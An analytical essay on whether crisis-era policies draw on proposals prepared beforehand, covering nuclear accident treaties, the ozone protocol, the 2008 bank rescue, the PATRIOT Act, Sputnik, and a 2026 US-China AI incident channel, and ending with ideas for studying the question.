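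The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 did not produce a treaty, even though the IAEA and its model agreements were available. Very little radiation escaped, and governments saw the accident as a failure of American regulation that the United States could correct by itself. But the accident made the agency reconsider its emergency plans. In February 1982 its board asked for a group of experts, whose work became the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). Guidelines on warning other countries followed in 1985.

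After Chernobyl, the IAEA's board asked for two treaties that took existing guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries had drafts ready by mid-August, according to the IAEA. The agency controlled the process, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were members, so neither had to accept a text from its rival.

The purpose of the guidelines hardly changed when they became treaties, but governments were careful about what they made compulsory. For example, they do not have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The lawyer Peter Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, regards the treaties as a considerable achievement that also showed how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home. A law journal note, *Cherobyl* [sic], recommended extending the duty to warn to less serious incidents.

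Mikhail Gorbachev had something to gain from the plan, since he was using the Chernobyl accident to put pressure on Washington. In a televised speech on 14 May 1986, he called for an international system of prompt warnings, extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, and invited Ronald Reagan to discuss a test ban, possibly in Hiroshima. His political use of the accident did little harm to the warning system, because a government that receives a warning learns where radiation may be heading, which gives it no advantage in an arms race. The drafts had been available for years without helping anyone compete.

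Chernobyl supports publishing harmless proposals early, but the comparison with Three Mile Island shows that having a draft ready is not enough. Unlike the earlier accident, Chernobyl spread fallout over much of Europe and left the Soviet government with a reputation to repair.

### An ozone treaty begun before the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, followed in September 1987.

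Proposals for limits were already public, and several suited the countries that made them. The United States, which had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, joined a group of countries that wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have constrained it little because its factories had spare capacity. Each side asked its commercial rivals to make most of the changes. The Montreal Protocol instead required industrial countries to halve production and consumption of CFCs across all uses by 1999. In 1990 governments agreed to end production.

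The ozone hole is a weaker example of a warning shot than its fame suggests. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole did not drive the talks, since scientists had not yet established its cause. Public alarm may still have helped, but so did DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, when it decided in 1986 to support international limits. The early proposals gave negotiators several years to learn which terms favoured whom, and this may have mattered more than having a finished text.

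### Three American laws

The original documents behind the three American laws that gabsherm cites support the case for preparation but complicate each example.

The first is the 2008 bank rescue, which gabsherm traces to a three-page proposal that the Treasury had written months earlier. That account combines two documents. In April 2008 the Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo of about ten pages called "Break the Glass", which proposed buying $500 billion of troubled mortgage assets from banks and discussed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. The three-page draft law came in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

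The April memo is an example of a reserve proposal. Publishing it could have frightened investors and helped cause the collapse it was meant to deal with, but keeping it secret also meant that critics couldn't examine it. Lawmakers had only days to study the September draft, which would have prevented courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress added oversight and approved up to $700 billion on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion of this on bank shares, and in December it lent to carmakers from the same fund. Changing the plan may have been sensible, but Congress had approved the money mainly on the understanding that the Treasury would buy mortgage assets.

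The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, by contrast, worked largely in public. Congress had created it to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, and its members included four serving legislators. In March 2020 it published more than 80 recommendations. That December, investigators revealed that hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, as the commission had recommended. By gabsherm's count, officials carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations over five years.

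However, Congress had already put more than twenty of the recommendations into a defence bill, which it passed two days before the SolarWinds attack became public. The reporting law took another 15 months, during which a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Having legislators among its members therefore contributed at least as much to the commission's success as the crisis did. The reporting rule kept its purpose, and publishing it early did no obvious harm.

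The third law, the PATRIOT Act, shows how prepared proposals can serve ends that their critics fear. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Bill Clinton's administration asked Congress for wider use of "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress left this out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law. In 2000 the administration proposed extending the rules for tracing phone calls to the internet. The PATRIOT Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed roving wiretaps in intelligence investigations and extended the tracing rules to the internet.

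The act also let investigators search property and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2013, they made 11,129 requests to use this power or extend its use. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The government also used the act's section on business records to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

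Congress passed these powers in a hurry despite years of public argument, but opponents won an expiry date for some of them, including the section on business records. Congress therefore had to revisit that section, and in 2015 it ended the bulk collection of phone records. The power to delay telling people about a search had no expiry date.

### Sputnik and the plans that were ready

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach them. The National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, and Congress put large sums into education.

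Some of the plans put forward after Sputnik were older than the crisis. Representative Carl Elliott had held hearings on federal scholarships in August 1957, and other supporters had been seeking federal money for education for years. After Sputnik they argued that the money was needed for defence. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 replaced the proposed general scholarships with loans that favoured science, mathematics and foreign languages, and required students to swear loyalty to the United States. A secret study of civil defence, begun in the spring of 1957, had grown into a broader review of American strategy by November, when it was delivered. It recommended many more missiles, and leaks from it fed fears of a missile gap.

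The United States also had a plan for cooperation ready. In January 1957 it had proposed at the United Nations that countries open their tests of space vehicles to international inspection. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept this after Sputnik, because inspection would have exposed the rockets that had just put it ahead. The United States had also found a competitive use for scientific cooperation before the first launch. A secret policy of 1955 supported launching a satellite as part of a genuine international research programme, partly to establish that satellites could pass over any country, a freedom that American spy satellites would later need.

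What follows a crisis therefore depends on the kind of shock as well as on the proposals already prepared. Chernobyl revealed a hazard that several countries shared, whereas Sputnik revealed that one rival was ahead. An alarming new AI model can reveal both a shared hazard and a rival's lead.

Every adopted plan in the table had an earlier version. Public discussion did not reliably protect a plan's purpose, since the surveillance powers and the education plan both changed after years of debate.

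| Adopted measure | Public before the crisis? | Who controlled the early version? | What changed on adoption or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident treaties | Yes | An international agency | Voluntary guidance became binding |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Competing groups of governments | Broader limits replaced terms that suited one side |
| Bank rescue | No | The Treasury | Money for mortgage assets went to bank shares and carmakers |
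| Cyberattack reporting | Yes | A commission with legislators on it | Little |
| PATRIOT Act | Much of it | Law enforcement officials | Powers passed to fight terrorism served other purposes |
| Education aid after Sputnik | Yes | Members of Congress | General scholarships became loans tied to defence |

### Where the AI incident channel came from

The closest precedent for the AI incident channel of September 2026 is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, diplomats depended on slow messages. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling how he prayed that a telegraph messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963. The idea was public before the crisis. The editor of *Parade*, an American magazine, had campaigned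 for a hotline since 1960, and the United States had proposed faster communications at disarmament talks in April 1962.

Proposals for AI followed a similar course over about five years. CNAS (January 2021), a Washington think tank, suggested ways for countries to prevent accidental conflict involving military AI, including notifying and monitoring one another. According to Ruhl, a US national commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition.

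Suspicion was already strong in 2022, when Foreign Policy reported that one side saw the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons, while American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also blame the mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials.

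Ruhl published the hotline proposal three weeks after that meeting. It covered civilian and military AI, and Ruhl suggested that each government might also warn the other about major training runs and new military systems. But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Sullivan privately urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

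Officials became interested again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks. Soon afterwards, Elmgren and Koh posted an unfinished design, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and invited comments. Civilian agencies would run a voluntary channel for technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The two governments would discuss attacks by either one through other channels, and neither side would gain an advantage from taking part.

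On 20 September, Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced an agreement within a week.

The result resembles the published proposals, especially in separating safety from export controls. But any official who remembered Geneva might have made the same choice, and no public record shows which proposals the negotiators read. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel has no verification or enforcement. It also does not commit either side to the warnings about training runs that Ruhl wanted. More detailed plans could still be useful as officials decide how the channel will work. For example,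 Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that officials agree on definitions, notification procedures and a way to review incidents.

Early publicity probably helped a little by making the idea familiar, and there is no sign that it did much harm. A government gains little by stealing a plan for a telephone line. Publicity can still hinder talks, because Chinese officials can read what other Americans want from them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted agreements that would probably limit China's AI development but place only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such comments could confirm Sullivan's description of how China sees these offers, though China still accepted the channel.

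A communication channel agreed in advance may still fail in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

### Evidence for publishing or holding back

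Like the nuclear cases, these are famous ones, so they say little about how often preparation succeeds. Suppose researchers examined ten crisis laws and found an earlier draft behind every one. If specialists had written 200 drafts altogether, each had only a 5% chance of adoption. Suppose also that 150 of the drafts were public and that eight of the ten laws came from these. Publication would seem to have a strong advantage, but published drafts would have succeeded 5.3% of the time and withheld drafts 4% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

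The number of withheld drafts is especially hard to find out. People know about the Treasury memo because the banks needed rescuing. If the banks had recovered in the summer of 2008, the memo might have stayed private. Research groups could reduce this problem by depositing dated copies of unpublished proposals in an archive that opens after ten years. Researchers could then count the plans that nobody used, as well as those that leaked or that someone else published first.

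Drafting records would help show whether earlier work influenced an agreement. An IAEA volume prints the working drafts of the Chernobyl treaties alongside the older guidelines, so anyone can compare them. Similar records from the September 2026 negotiations, and interviews with both sides, could show whether officials borrowed from published proposals or arrived at the same ideas independently.

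An experiment could test more directly whether to publish proposals or share them privately. An organisation with 40 harmless proposals could publish 20 chosen at random and describe the other 20 only in private briefings for officials from both countries. After a year, researchers could ask which proposals officials remembered, which they had used, and whether anyone had adopted only the parts that restrained a rival. If private briefings led to as much use and less capture, that would be a good reason not to publish. With so few proposals, only a large difference would be convincing, and the organisation could not safely include the designs most likely to do harm.

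Evidence is scarcest for crises between rivals. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, while Sputnik led to more missiles, but two cases cannot show how rivals usually respond. Researchers could also study smaller incidents, such as collisions between ships or aircraft, and record which proposals were available each time.
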